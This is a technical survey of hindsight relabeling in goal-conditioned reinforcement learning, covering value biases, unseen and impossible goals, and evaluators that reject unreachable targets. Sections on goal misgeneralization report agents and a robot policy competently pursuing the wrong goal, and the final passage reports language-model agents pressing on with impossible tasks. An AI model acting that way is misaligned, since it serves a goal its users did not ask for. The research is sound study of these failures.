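The state w is a subgoal between s and g, and a_w is an action taken there. If w is four steps from s and g is four steps from w, the product is γ⁴ · γ⁴ = γ⁸, the correct value for a goal eight steps away. Each round of updates can double the length of the routes with correct values. A goal 1,024 steps away then takes as few as ten rounds, compared with about a thousand for one-step updates.

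Chowdhury and colleagues prove two propositions about the weaknesses of this rule. The first shows that it can overestimate values in a stochastic environment. Let d_G(s, g) be the smallest number of moves from s to g, counting any move that some action has a chance of making. If the dataset contains every possible move, the rule, written for state values, converges to γ raised to the power d_G(s, g), which is the value of the luckiest possible route. This is never below the true optimal value, and equals it only if some policy is certain to reach g in exactly d_G(s, g) steps. The two are always equal in a deterministic environment, but they can differ in a stochastic one, and more data don't remove the error.

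Their example is a teleporter. From s, the only action leads to A or B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. With γ = 0.99, the true value of s is

½ · 0.99² + ½ · 0.99¹¹ = 0.938

The rule gives 0.99² = 0.980, as if the agent could choose to land at A. This corresponds to a distance of 2 steps, while the true value corresponds to 6.4. The error comes from giving every recorded transition the value γ, as if the agent could repeat it at will. Multiplying correct values would not cause an overestimate, because the inequality behind the rule also holds in stochastic environments.

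The second proposition concerns which pairs of state s and goal g get trained. Transitive RL takes its subgoals from the trajectory that contains both s and g, so it trains a pair only if g comes after s in that trajectory. All other pairs keep their initial values if the values are stored in a table, or get whatever values a neural network generalizes to them. In the earlier example with two trajectories, the rule would train the same 9 of 24 pairs as *future*.

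### The one-step target and the weight

GTRL draws half of the critic's goals from later in the same trajectory and half from the whole dataset. A goal from the whole dataset usually has no subgoal, but it can always have a one-step target:

- 1 if g is the current state
- γ if g is the next state
- γ · Q(s′, a′, g) otherwise, where a′ is the next recorded action

For the teleporter and an independently drawn g, this target is 0.980 after landing at A and 0.895 after landing at B, which average to the correct value, 0.938. GTRL fits the plain average of the targets for independently drawn goals. For goals from the same trajectory, it uses the larger of the one-step target and the product through a subgoal, and it fits a level above the average to favor good subgoals.

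Goals from the same trajectory still cause hindsight bias, so GTRL multiplies their loss by

h = Q(s, a, g) / (γ · V(s′, g))

where V(s′, g) is the value of the next state. The numerator averages over everything the action could have led to, and the denominator describes what it did lead to. In the teleporter example, h is 0.938/0.980 = 0.96 after landing at A and 0.938/0.895 = 1.05 after landing at B. In a deterministic environment it is always 1. GTRL takes both values from the critic, keeps the weights between 0.5 and 2 and then rescales them to average 1.

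When an outcome rules out the goal, as the trap at the fork does, there are no relabeled failures to weight more heavily, so this weight has the same problem as the plain inverse ratio. Suppose g makes up 1% of the states in the dataset. With GTRL's mixture of goals, about 97% of the samples that pair the gamble with g are successes. The exact weight for those successes, 0.25, would lower the estimated success rate only to 90%. But GTRL calculates the weight from the critic, which already overvalues the gamble, so the weight stays near 1. The estimate, using plain averages, therefore stays at about 97%.

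Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that, for a finite table, GTRL's final values lie between those of the recorded behavior and those of the luckiest route. The optimal values lie in the same range, so the proof does not show that GTRL finds them.

### Results on the teleport and stitch tasks

Chowdhury and colleagues tested GTRL on 19 OGBench tasks. In the four teleport tasks, a point-shaped agent or a four-legged robot moves through a maze where each teleporter leads to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. In the five stitch tasks, the training trajectories cover at most four maze cells, and the agent has to join up to eight of them. These tasks also include a humanoid and a four-legged robot that dribbles a ball. The other ten tasks are deterministic and cover navigation, object handling and puzzles. Each success rate is an average over four training runs and five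 test goals:

| Tasks | GTRL | Best other method | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | 42.2% | 38.0% (GCIVL) | 32.5% |
| Stitch | 35.2% | 24.8% (QRL) | 9.8% |
| Deterministic | 72.7% | 55.2% (Transitive RL) | 55.2% |

GTRL had the highest average in every group of tasks, but not on every task. On the stitch task with a point-shaped agent, QRL reached 84% and no other method passed 34%. On the other four stitch tasks, QRL averaged 10% and GTRL at least 35%. On the task of arranging two cubes, implicit Q-learning reached 64% and GTRL 37%. Chowdhury and colleagues tuned three of GTRL's settings for each task but left the other methods at their existing defaults, so some of GTRL's lead may come from tuning.

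GCIVL came second on the teleport tasks, even though it can't distinguish a good action from a lucky exit, because it fits state values to the higher targets in the data without taking the action into account. It beat several methods that can make this distinction, so a high score on these tasks is weak evidence that a method's values are unbiased. The separate tests of GTRL's components are more informative.

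Without independent goals, the success rate fell by up to 60.6 percentage points on the deterministic tasks and up to 20.1 on the stochastic ones. Deterministic tasks have no hindsight bias, so most of the benefit there must come from training on more state-goal pairs. Success fell almost as much when goals from the same trajectory always used the product through a subgoal as their target, instead of the larger target.

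Fitting an above-average level for independent goals as well lowered success by 40.2 points in the large humanoid maze, where the full method had reached only 41%, and by about 9 points on the stochastic tasks. Setting the weight h to 1 everywhere had a much smaller effect than removing independent goals, lowering success on the stochastic tasks and slightly on the deterministic ones. The exact weight on deterministic tasks is already 1, so the small drop there probably comes from errors in the critic or chance differences between runs.

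Chowdhury and colleagues name two limitations. Pairs that no trajectory connects still depend on slow one-step updates, because the data contain no subgoal for them. The critic's errors also carry over into the weight. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest learning subgoals for the unconnected pairs and estimating the weight separately.

### Independent goals are usually still visited states

A goal can be independent of the outcome and still come from the data. C-learning, contrastive RL, TMD and GTRL all draw their random goals from recorded states. δ-DQN did the same on the robot arm, where Blier and Ollivier didn't assume they knew the goal distribution. Drawing goals this way trains more pairs but doesn't add any goals outside the visited states.

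On the torus, δ-DQN drew goals uniformly from the whole space, which includes unachieved goals. Generating new goals can also include them. But if the agent never achieves a goal, the first term of δ-DQN never raises that goal's value, and the second term has no reward to pass back. When values are stored in a table, the goal's value falls to 0, whether or not the agent could have reached it.

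## Asking for a reachable goal the agent never achieved

Sooner or later, someone will ask a trained agent for a goal it never achieved in training, such as a box position that no episode reached or a room outside the recorded route. The goal may be perfectly reachable. How the agent responds depends on how the goal relates to its training data:

| The goal's place in training | Training samples for that goal | What determines its value |
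|---|---|---|
| Commanded but never achieved | Only failures | Mainly the training itself, which pushes the value down |
| Never trained, but lies among achieved goals | None | How the network interpolates |
| Never trained, and lies outside all achieved goals | None | How the network extrapolates |

### Commanded but never achieved

Suppose the agent is often told to reach g, but no transition in its data reaches it. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.98, the Bellman target for g is always −1 plus 0.98 times the best value at the next state. In a table that starts at 0, the values fall to −1 after one round of updates, −1.98 after two and −2.94 after three. They settle at −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50, the correct value for a goal that no behavior can reach. If g is really ten steps away, the right action should be worth about −8.3. But the table gives every action −50, so the agent treats a reachable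 goal as unreachable and has no reason to prefer one action over another.

In a deterministic world, this applies only to actions the agent has tried. Every route to an unachieved goal includes at least one untried action, and in a table that action keeps its starting value. If the starting value is 0, untried actions look better than tried ones, so an agent that is still collecting data will try them and may find g. An offline learner cannot try them. With a neural network, untried actions often stop looking better, because updates that lower the values of tried actions tend to lower the values of similar untried ones.

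The pick-and-place arm that never lifted its box was in this situation, since it failed at every target in the air. Matthews and colleagues describe a similar problem in Craftax. If a network trains only on commanded goals, its values stay near zero for a goal the agent has never achieved on command. They solved this by mixing in values from their all-goals network, which also learns from accidental successes. The agent then sometimes achieved the goal on command, which gave the first network successes to learn from. This works only if the agent achieves the goal by accident at least once.

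### Why bit-flipping generalizes to new goals

Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote that HER with a powerful neural network lets an agent learn to achieve a goal "even if it has never observed it during training". Their bit-flipping results support this, because almost every 50-bit target was new to the agent.

However, bit-flipping is an unusually favorable case. The test targets are new strings, but they come from the same uniform distribution as the commanded goals. The task also breaks down into parts the agent has already seen. Whether to flip a bit depends only on its current and target values, which gives four combinations per bit and 200 for the whole string. A few dozen episodes would contain nearly all of them.

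Now suppose the last bit is 0 in every state and goal used for training. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so the weights attached to the goal's last bit keep their random starting values. If someone commands a goal that ends in 1, the network's output depends partly on those random values, even though the other 49 bits are familiar.

OGBench's puzzle tasks test a similar ability on a harder problem. A robot arm presses buttons to produce a color pattern, and there are up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible patterns. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) describes the tasks as tests of combinatorial generalization.

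When goals are positions in space, an agent almost never trains on the exact coordinates it later receives, so almost every success is a success on a new goal in a narrow sense. Such a success can prove little. In an example from *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training goals lie only on the black squares of a chessboard, and an agent may reach the white squares by interpolating between them. To test extrapolation, the paper instead puts training goals near the center of the map and test goals near the edge.

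### Half a circle of training goals

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study of extrapolation. In its simplest experiment, a point moves on a plane by at most one unit per step along each axis. The training trajectories and goals lie mainly in the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all the way around this circle and around a larger one of radius 20. The best rule is simply to move toward the goal.

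They compared several offline methods, including GCSL, which imitates relabeled data. WGCSL is a weighted version that gives more influence to actions a critic rates highly. GOAT, their own method, adds a group of critics and gives more weight to state-goal pairs on which they disagree. CQL is pessimistic, which means that it lowers the values of actions missing from the data. The table gives average success rates over five runs:

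| Method | 10 expert trajectories: radius 10 | 10 expert trajectories: radius 20 | 50 noisy trajectories: radius 10 | 50 noisy trajectories: radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 86% | 48% | 100% | 92% |
| WGCSL | 82% | 40% | 96% | 81% |
| GCSL | 72% | 3% | 98% | 33% |
| Behavioral cloning without relabeling | 67% | 45% | 57% | 10% |
| CQL with HER | 39% | 1% | 84% | 75% |
| DDPG with HER | 0% | 0% | 60% | 16% |

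If the test goals are evenly spaced, an agent that can reach only the upper half of the smaller circle scores 50%, so WGCSL, which scored 82%, must have reached at least 64% of the goals in the lower half. With expert data, CQL's trajectories stayed in the upper half, and no setting of its pessimism raised its success on the larger circle above 9%. CQL did much better with 50 noisy trajectories, which covered more of the plane.

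DDPG with HER failed for a different reason. With ten trajectories, it missed even the goals in the familiar half because it overvalued actions that were not in the data. An online agent would try those actions and correct the error. The result is therefore a reason for caution about using this method offline, but it is weak evidence about how well HER generalizes when the agent can collect its own data.

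### What the generalization bound means here

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an imitation policy can fall short of an expert on a new distribution of starting states and goals. With high probability, the loss in value is at most

2R_max/(1 − γ)² · [imitation error + expert gap + d₁(T, S) + sampling error]

R_max is the largest possible reward per step. The imitation error measures how badly the policy copies its training target, and the expert gap measures how far that target is from a true expert. The sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows. The distribution-shift term compares the test distribution T with the training distribution S:

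d₁(T, S) = 2 · the largest difference |P_T(J) − P_S(J)| for any set J of state-goal pairs

Suppose the training goals are spread evenly over the upper half of the smaller circle and the test goals are spread evenly over all of it. Half of the test goals lie where there are no training goals, so d₁ = 2 · 0.5 = 1. On the larger circle, every test goal is new, so d₁ has its maximum value of 2.

With γ = 0.98 and a maximum reward of 1, the factor in front of the brackets is 5,000. The bound therefore allows a loss of at least 5,000 on the smaller circle, although no policy can lose more than 50. For the bound to fall below 50, d₁ would have to be below 0.01, so fewer than one test goal in 200 could come from the new region.

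The shift term also gives a goal just outside the training region the same weight as one far away, and it doesn't depend on the network. It therefore can't explain why some methods extrapolate better than others.

A second theorem shows that training evenly across all state-goal pairs minimizes the worst-case shift, which is why GOAT reweights its samples. But reweighting can't create samples in the lower half of the circle.

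### The robot tests

Yang and colleagues then built 26 tasks with a simulated arm and hand. They filtered the training data so that all achieved goals lay in one region, such as the right side of the table. Nine tasks tested the agents under familiar conditions, and 17 moved the goal, the starting position or both into the excluded region. These are the average success rates:

| Method | 9 familiar tasks | 17 shifted tasks |
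|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% |
| WGCSL | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| GoFAR | 83.3% | 40.5% |
| CQL with HER | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| GCSL | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| DDPG with HER | 44.6% | 23.7% |

In four of the 17 shifted tasks, the goal is in the familiar region and only the starting position is new. On the other 13, GOAT averaged about 66%. Its settings were tuned for each group of tasks, which may have helped it.

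Good performance on familiar goals did not reliably predict performance on new ones. In a task where the arm had to lift a box, the training data excluded high targets. Success rates for low and high targets were 100% and 72% for GOAT, 100% and 45% for CQL with HER, and 95% and 8% for GoFAR. GoFAR, another weighted imitation method, doesn't relabel goals. Adding relabeling raised its average on the shifted tasks substantially, so relabeling can help even with goals that never appear as relabels. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of state-goal pairs.

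Success may drop on far or high targets partly because those tasks are harder. Comparing the two sides of the table is fairer because they are roughly mirror images. GOAT pushed objects to their targets in 96% of trials when object and target were both on the familiar right side, but in 61% when both were on the left.

### Newer results

The network's design can extend what the agent learns from its training goals. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a network with built-in rotational symmetry. If the state and the goal both rotate by a multiple of 45 degrees, the policy's horizontal movements rotate by the same amount. After training on only five demonstrations of a reaching task, this network succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 57% for standard contrastive RL. With ten demonstrations, the rates were 97% and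 90%. These tests did not exclude any region of goals, but the same symmetry should help with directions missing from the training goals, because what the agent learns about one direction also applies to others. It would not help with higher or more distant targets.

Much of the recent work tests stitching, which is easier because the goal itself is in the data. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) treats a state-goal pair as familiar if one of the policies that collected the data would go from the state to the goal, while a new pair may require switching between those policies.

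On OGBench's stitch tasks, *MSPR* (2026) reports average success rates of 87% for HIQL (a method that chooses subgoals along the way), 61% for the paper's own method, and 32% for behavioral cloning. These results are evidence that agents can combine known routes well, but not that they can reach a place no recording visited.

### Does a goal input prevent goal misgeneralization?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent learns to collect a coin that is always in the same place. When the coin is moved, the agent may still avoid every obstacle on its way to the usual spot. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything useful.

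An explicit goal input doesn't fully prevent this, because training ties the input to behavior only for the goals it includes. Among those goals, the agent can't succeed by always going to the same place, since hindsight relabeling pairs similar states with many different goals.

Suppose, as in the half-circle experiment, that every training goal (x, y) has y ≥ 0. The agent could learn to move toward (x, y) or toward (x, |y|). Both rules choose the same action for every training goal, so the training data fit both equally well. An agent that learned the second rule still uses its goal input, but when given the goal (0, −10), it travels efficiently to (0, 10) and stops there. This example is hypothetical, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the better methods often learned something closer to the correct rule.

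The best recent evidence for this kind of failure comes from robots that follow written instructions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a robot policy trained by imitation, on changed instructions and scenes. In 69% of 381 trials, the robot carried out a familiar behavior, usually the original task or another task from its training. It followed the new requirement at least approximately in 27% of trials, and its behavior broke down completely in 4%.

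In nine trials, they swapped the objects' positions and also moved the target by 10 centimeters. Each time, the robot adjusted its movement correctly but tracked the object in the familiar position, not the one named in the instruction. Using more of the original demonstrations did not fix this. Training on scenes where the same instruction requires different actions helped a lot. On a physical arm, it raised success with unfamiliar positions from 3 out of 40 trials to 35 out of 40, with the same number of demonstrations.

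These robots did not use hindsight relabeling, and their data tied each instruction to a narrow set of movements. A relabeled agent sees more goals in each situation, so it is probably less prone to this error inside its goal support, but relabeling doesn't protect it outside the support.

Two other studies suggest that behavior outside training can be purposeful without being what the designer wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger used an environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no clear reason.

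In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents without goal inputs to reach colored shapes in mazes. They then gave the agents pairs of objects that the agents had not trained on together. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a simple ranking of the objects predicted which one an agent would reach more often, although nothing in training required consistent preferences.

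These experiments show that success can fall sharply on excluded goals, that a robot can competently do the wrong task despite an explicit instruction, and that agents can have consistent preferences in unfamiliar situations. We can only infer that a hindsight-relabeled agent would competently pursue the wrong goal when asked for one outside its support. Yang and colleagues mainly measured whether agents reached the requested goal, not which goal they reached instead. CQL's tendency to stay in the upper half of the circle may be an example of pursuing the wrong goal, but it could also be a capability failure.

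### A held-out-goal test

Ordinary metrics can miss this problem. *Dueling World Models* (2026) describes a planner that uses a learned model of a small maze. The training episodes ended as soon as the agent reached the goal, so none of the 200,000 transitions started there. The model's predictions were very accurate on familiar data, but it placed the goal state 10.5 cells from its true position, and planning never succeeded. When the data-collecting agent could walk through the goal, planning succeeded every time, but the ordinary metrics did not change.

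A direct test is to exclude some reachable goals from training and ask for them afterwards:

1. Choose a region of goals to exclude. Train a reference agent without the exclusion to confirm that the goals are reachable.
2. Train a second agent with the same amount of data, but never command a goal in the region. Redraw every relabeled or random goal that falls inside it or within the success tolerance of its edge.
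3. Decide what to do with transitions that pass through the region. Keeping them tests new goals in familiar states. Removing whole trajectories, as Yang and colleagues did, tests new goals and new states together.
4. For each test goal, measure the distance to the nearest training goal.
5. Report the success rates of both agents for each range of distances.

The reference agent matters because distant goals are often harder to reach even when they aren't excluded from training. If the reference agent succeeds 90% of the time at a given distance and the restricted agent succeeds 40% of the time, the exclusion accounts for a loss of 50 percentage points. The restricted agent's result alone wouldn't show how much of its failure was due to the task's difficulty.

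Holding out small gaps between training goals tests interpolation, while holding out a region at the edge tests extrapolation. Testing new state-goal pairs needs a different design, such as the one in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), which keeps the states and goals familiar but holds out particular combinations of them.

Distance also needs a suitable definition. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close in space but many steps apart. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) measures success at points along the shortest path to a distant goal. All the methods did worse beyond a certain distance, which a single average would have hidden. When goals are images and have no obvious distance between them, disagreement among several critics may be a rough substitute. On the half-circle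 task, Yang and colleagues found that their critics agreed more about goals near those achieved in the data.

The test should also record where the agent ends up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates goal misgeneralization from incompetence by also scoring agents on a proxy goal, a plausible wrong goal never used as a training objective. The same check works here. If an agent asked for the left side of a table reliably places the box at the mirror-image position on the right, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. If the box ends up somewhere different each time, or never moves, the agent has probably lost the ability to do the task.

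## Asking for a goal that cannot be reached

A user may ask for a goal that the agent cannot reach, such as telling a robot arm to put a box beyond its reach, or a mobile robot to go back through a door that has locked behind it. The best response is to recognize the problem and either stop or choose another goal. An agent trained with hindsight relabeling may never have been trained on such a request.

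### Why later states never show an impossible goal

Under *future* and *final*, the recorded episode always contains a complete route from the state to the relabeled goal. However many episodes the agent collects, none of these relabeled samples pairs a state with an unreachable goal. The critic learns to tell near goals from distant ones, but its values for unreachable goals are extrapolations.

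Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021), in *Actionable Models*, describe a similar gap for actions. Relabeling shows which actions led to a goal, but not which would have missed it. They found that ordinary relabeling generally failed to produce useful values from offline robot data. They therefore push the values of unseen actions toward 0, concentrating on those with the highest current critic values. They also train on goals from anywhere in the dataset, some of which may be unreachable. If no recordings connect a trajectory to such a goal, the downward push eventually lowers the values along the whole trajectory. Because the method treats a goal with no recorded route as unreachable, it can also lower the value of a goal that has a good route nobody recorded.

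Commanded goals can give an agent examples of impossible requests, but an agent that receives only goals it has already observed, like the one in Craftax, gets few or none. Failing to reach an impossible goal is still ambiguous evidence, because a table's values fall just as low for a reachable goal that the agent has never achieved. Repeated failure is better evidence that a goal is impossible once the agent can reliably reach similar goals.

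The *episode* and *random* relabeling strategies can pair a transition with a goal state from earlier in the same episode or from another episode. The agent can usually still reach these goals if every move can be undone, but if some changes are permanent, a few of the pairs will have a goal it cannot reach, and it can learn from those pairs.

### Three kinds of target

Users are not the only source of impossible goals. Many planning agents contain a generator, a neural network that proposes targets such as the next state or a subgoal on the way to the final goal. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, sort these targets into three kinds and match each with an error that the agent can make:

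| Target | Definition | Matching error |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable (G.0) | Some policy can get there from the current state | E.0: the agent thinks the target is unreachable and may turn to a riskier one |
| Never real (G.1) | The target is not a state of the environment at all | E.1: the agent thinks the target is reachable and commits to it |
| Closed off (G.2) | The target is a real state, but no policy can get there from the current state | E.2: the agent thinks the target is reachable and commits to it |

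The main test environment, SwordShieldMonster, is a grid with randomly placed lava. The agent moves one cell at a time and has to collect a sword and a shield before it approaches a monster. The episode ends if the agent touches lava or meets the monster without both items. A picture of the grid with no agent in it is a never-real target, and so is a plausible-looking picture of the agent standing in a spot surrounded by lava.

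Some targets become unreachable because the agent can't put an item down. Once it picks up the sword, every state without the sword is out of reach for the rest of the episode. The two items divide the states into four classes: neither item, sword only, shield only, and both. An agent with only one item can't return to "neither" or switch to having only the other item, and an agent with both can't reach the other three classes. Of the 16 combinations of current class and target class, 7 are impossible.

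A planner can choose an impossible target because it looks like a shortcut. Suppose the real route to the monster takes 12 steps, which gives a discount of 0.98¹² = 0.78. The generator proposes an imaginary state that seems to be three steps away and three steps from success. If the planner uses both estimates, the route through that state has a discount of 0.98⁶ = 0.89, so the planner chooses it. But the route's value also depends on the chance of reaching the state, which here is zero.

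A target can also be a set of states, such as "cube at this spot, arm anywhere". Zhao and colleagues prove that removing all the impossible states from a set doesn't change the probability of reaching it. A set is therefore unreachable only if every state in it is unreachable.

### Estimating the number of steps

Zhao and colleagues add an evaluator to the planning agent. It watches the agent's transitions and the generator's proposals, and learns how many steps the agent needs to get from a state s to a target g. After each transition to a successor s′, the update is

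D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target and infinite if the episode ends at s′ without satisfying it. This update is off-policy, like the Q-learning update.

When a target is reachable, correct distances spread backwards from it, as values do in the Bellman update. An unreachable target gives the updates no correct distance to start from. Each update sets a state's estimated distance to one step more than the next state's, so with repeated training all the estimates grow toward infinity.

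A network can't output infinity, so the evaluator predicts a distribution over 16 bins. The first 15 stand for exactly 1 to 15 steps, and the last covers anything longer, including "never". Each update moves the probability one bin to the right unless the next state satisfies the target. If the evaluator initially predicts that an impossible target is three steps away, 13 rounds of exact updates move all the probability into the last bin. Adding up the first few bins gives the chance of reaching a target within that many steps. A planner can use the first bin alone to check whether an imagined next state is realistic.

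Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, had already used a catch-all last bin for this purpose. Their agent plans routes through a graph of states it has visited, using learned distances as the lengths of the connections. If the network wrongly predicts a short distance between two faraway states, the search uses this "wormhole" as though the agent could teleport. A graph of 1,000 states has about a million ordered pairs, so even one false shortcut in 10,000 pairs would leave about 100 in the graph. Combining several independently initialized networks was crucial for planning from images.

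With 16 bins, a target 20 steps away falls in the last bin, along with targets that are impossible to reach. This matters little for choosing nearby subgoals, but an evaluator that judges a user's final goals would need to cover longer distances.

The evaluator estimates what the agent's current policy can do, not what the best possible policy could do. Early in training, a hard but reachable goal may therefore look impossible. If the agent always rejects such goals, it may never get the practice that would correct the estimate.

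### Which targets the evaluator trains on

The update can push an impossible target toward infinity only if that target appears in training. Zhao and colleagues therefore add two relabeling rules to *episode*. The first, *pertask*, draws targets from any episode of the same training task, which makes it a version of *random* for agents that train on several tasks. The second, *generate*, takes a target from the planner's generator and attaches it to a stored transition.

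Matthews and colleagues trace relabeling with generated goals to work from 2018. Zhao and colleagues add the deliberate use of generated targets as examples of goals that cannot be reached.

Their default mixture first chooses *episode* with probability 2/3 and *pertask* with probability 1/3. It then replaces the chosen target with a generated one a quarter of the time, which gives these shares:

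| Rule | Share | What it can teach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Episode* | 50% | Short distances between states in one episode, and some states that the agent closed off earlier in it | Targets from other episodes and never-real targets |
| *Pertask* | 25% | Long distances, and closed-off states visited in other episodes | Never-real targets |
| *Generate* | 25% | Never-real targets, and any closed-off ones that the generator proposes | Targets that the generator doesn't currently propose |

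Suppose an agent picks up a sword and then a shield in one recording, and picks them up in the opposite order in another. An agent with only the sword can never reach a state where it has only the shield. Neither recording contains both states, so *episode* never trains on this impossible pair, but *pertask* can because it combines states from different recordings. If the visited states were spread evenly over the four classes, at least 7/16 (44%) of *pertask*'s pairs would be impossible.

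Half of the mixture still comes from *episode* because nearby reachable targets matter most for the planner. Every sample used on an impossible or distant target leaves one fewer for learning short routes. *Generate* also takes extra computation because the generator has to run during training.

### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained their planning agents for 1.5 million interactions on 50 fixed tasks, most on 12-by-12 grids. Training episodes could start from any state that didn't end the episode. This sped up learning but made many episodes short, so relabeling within an episode covered even fewer distances. The evaluator was a small three-layer network. Each result is an average over 20 independent runs.

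The test of generalization used 80 new tasks, 20 at each of four lava densities (0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55). These densities average 0.4, the density used in training. The agent always started without either item and as far from the monster as possible. The grids are small enough that dynamic programming could be used to calculate the true distance to every target and identify exactly which targets were impossible to reach.

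They tested the evaluator on three agents that use targets differently. Skipper builds a graph of proposed subgoals and plans a route through it. LEAP searches for one short sequence of subgoals leading to the final goal. Dyna predicts the next state after an action and updates its value estimates from the predicted transition.

About 3% of the targets proposed to Skipper did not exist, and about 5% existed but could not be reached. These rates matter because a planner compares many proposals. If 20 independent proposals each have an 8% chance of being impossible, the chance that at least one is impossible is 81%. The planner tends to pick an impossible target whenever it looks like a shortcut.

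With the evaluator, Skipper's distance estimates were much more accurate for both kinds of impossible target. Skipper chose these targets less often and did better on the new tasks. Its estimates for distant reachable targets also improved, which Zhao and colleagues credit to *pertask*.

LEAP is more fragile because one impossible subgoal ruins the whole sequence. On the 12-by-12 version of SwordShieldMonster, it failed so often that the results were hard to interpret, so the researchers used an 8-by-8 grid. On that grid, too, the mixtures with added relabeling rules reduced impossible subgoals and improved performance on new tasks.

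The experiments were repeated in RandDistShift, a simpler grid where the agent in effect already has both items and only has to reach a goal. This grid has no closed-off targets, and LEAP gained much more from the evaluator there than in SwordShieldMonster.

Dyna skipped an update when the evaluator gave the imagined next state less than a 5% chance of being one step away. With these updates skipped, its values were closer to optimal and it performed better on the training tasks. Zhao and colleagues did not test Dyna on new tasks, because agents that plan only to improve their training tend to generalize less well.

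The best mixture depended on the agent and the environment. In SwordShieldMonster, *episode* with *pertask* worked best for Skipper, as expected, because most impossible targets there are closed-off states. But *episode* with *generate* worked best for LEAP there, probably because it made LEAP's estimates for reachable targets more accurate. The 50/25/25 mixture is therefore a compromise for a designer who doesn't know which impossible targets will be most common.

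The generator and the evaluator need different training data. The generator proposed far fewer unreachable targets when it trained on *future* goals than when it trained on *episode* or *pertask* goals. *Future* provides only reachable examples, which suits the generator, but the evaluator needs unreachable examples as well.

### Limits of the grid results

These experiments are good evidence that the evaluator can reject impossible targets in small, fully visible worlds. Judging targets is easier in such worlds because a state either matches a target exactly or it doesn't, whereas a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. To apply the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that plans with a learned model of video games, Zhao and colleagues had to build a measure of similarity between states. After 100,000 interactions per Atari game, the gains were negligible. They suspect the agent's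 internal descriptions of states were still changing too much for the evaluator to learn from them, but they lacked the computing power to test this with longer training.

Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identifies the narrow range of environments and agents as the main limitation of this work. It also notes that some planners choose targets without checking whether they reached them. The evaluator can't learn from such targets, because its update requires information about when the agent has succeeded.

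Bad subgoals also occur outside grids. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studies a planner that uses a learned model to push a block into position. When the planner received real future states from the dataset as subgoals, it succeeded in 73.3% of trials. Its own subgoals were blurry and inconsistent with positions it could reach, and it carried them out less reliably. The low-level controller could therefore do much of the task, and poor subgoals were an important cause of failure. An evaluator might have helped, but *Mind the Gap* doesn't test one.

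An agent can also notice the problem during an attempt. *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents trained with HER in grids with unreachable areas and one-way moves. With exact values, the method would never choose an unreachable goal, but an agent using a learned critic can still choose one. The agent therefore gives up on a goal when its estimated value falls below the estimate from when the goal was chosen. In a deterministic environment, the true value never falls along the best route, so a drop means that the goal is unreachable or that an estimate was wrong. In a stochastic environment, one unlucky step can lower the value of a reachable goal, so a drop is a reason to reconsider the goal but doesn't prove that it is unreachable.

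### Whether this is goal misgeneralization

An agent that efficiently pursues an impossible subgoal looks like a case of goal misgeneralization. Zhao notes that the thesis was not built around this idea, but argues that rejecting bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization. Zhao also argues that better estimates of reachability reduce capability failures as well, because judging a target requires knowing what the agent can do.

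The overlap is only partial, because the agent's final goal in SwordShieldMonster is still to defeat the monster, and the impossible subgoal is a mistaken step toward it. Agents completed more tasks when the evaluator rejected such subgoals, which suggests that they had the right final goal but a wrong belief about how to reach it.

The evaluator would also miss the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent runs to the coin's usual place after someone has moved the coin. The agent can reach that place, so a reachability check would accept it as a target. The same applies to the hypothetical agent that goes to (0, 10) when asked for (0, −10).

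### A test with impossible goals

A standard evaluation contains only reachable goals, so an agent that never gives up loses nothing. Adding known-impossible goals shows whether it can tell the difference. The test works as follows:

1. Establish which goals are impossible. In a small grid, an exhaustive search can do this. Elsewhere, make a solvable task impossible by removing something it requires, such as the only key to a door.
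2. Pair each impossible goal with a similar reachable one. For a closed-off goal, use the same goal from two starting states, one before the irreversible change and one after it. Include never-real goals as well.
3. Give the agent a way to decline. This can be a stop action or a threshold on the value or estimated distance. Set any threshold on separate goals that are not part of the test.
4. Measure how often the agent continues with impossible goals and how often it rejects reachable ones. Report the second rate separately for near goals, distant goals and goals held out of training.
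5. Record what the agent does when it continues, including any irreversible actions.

A language-model agent's success rate does not show whether it will stop when a task is impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several agents could solve and removed the software tools that every successful attempt had used, which gave them 1,036 tasks labeled impossible. Qwen3.5-9B completed 57.9% of the original tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 51.1%, but Qwen3.5-9B wrongly continued with 73.9% of the impossible tasks, compared with 23.5% for GPT-5.5. A human check of 283 modified tasks confirmed that just over 94% were impossible. An agent that continues with one of the others may be right to do so.

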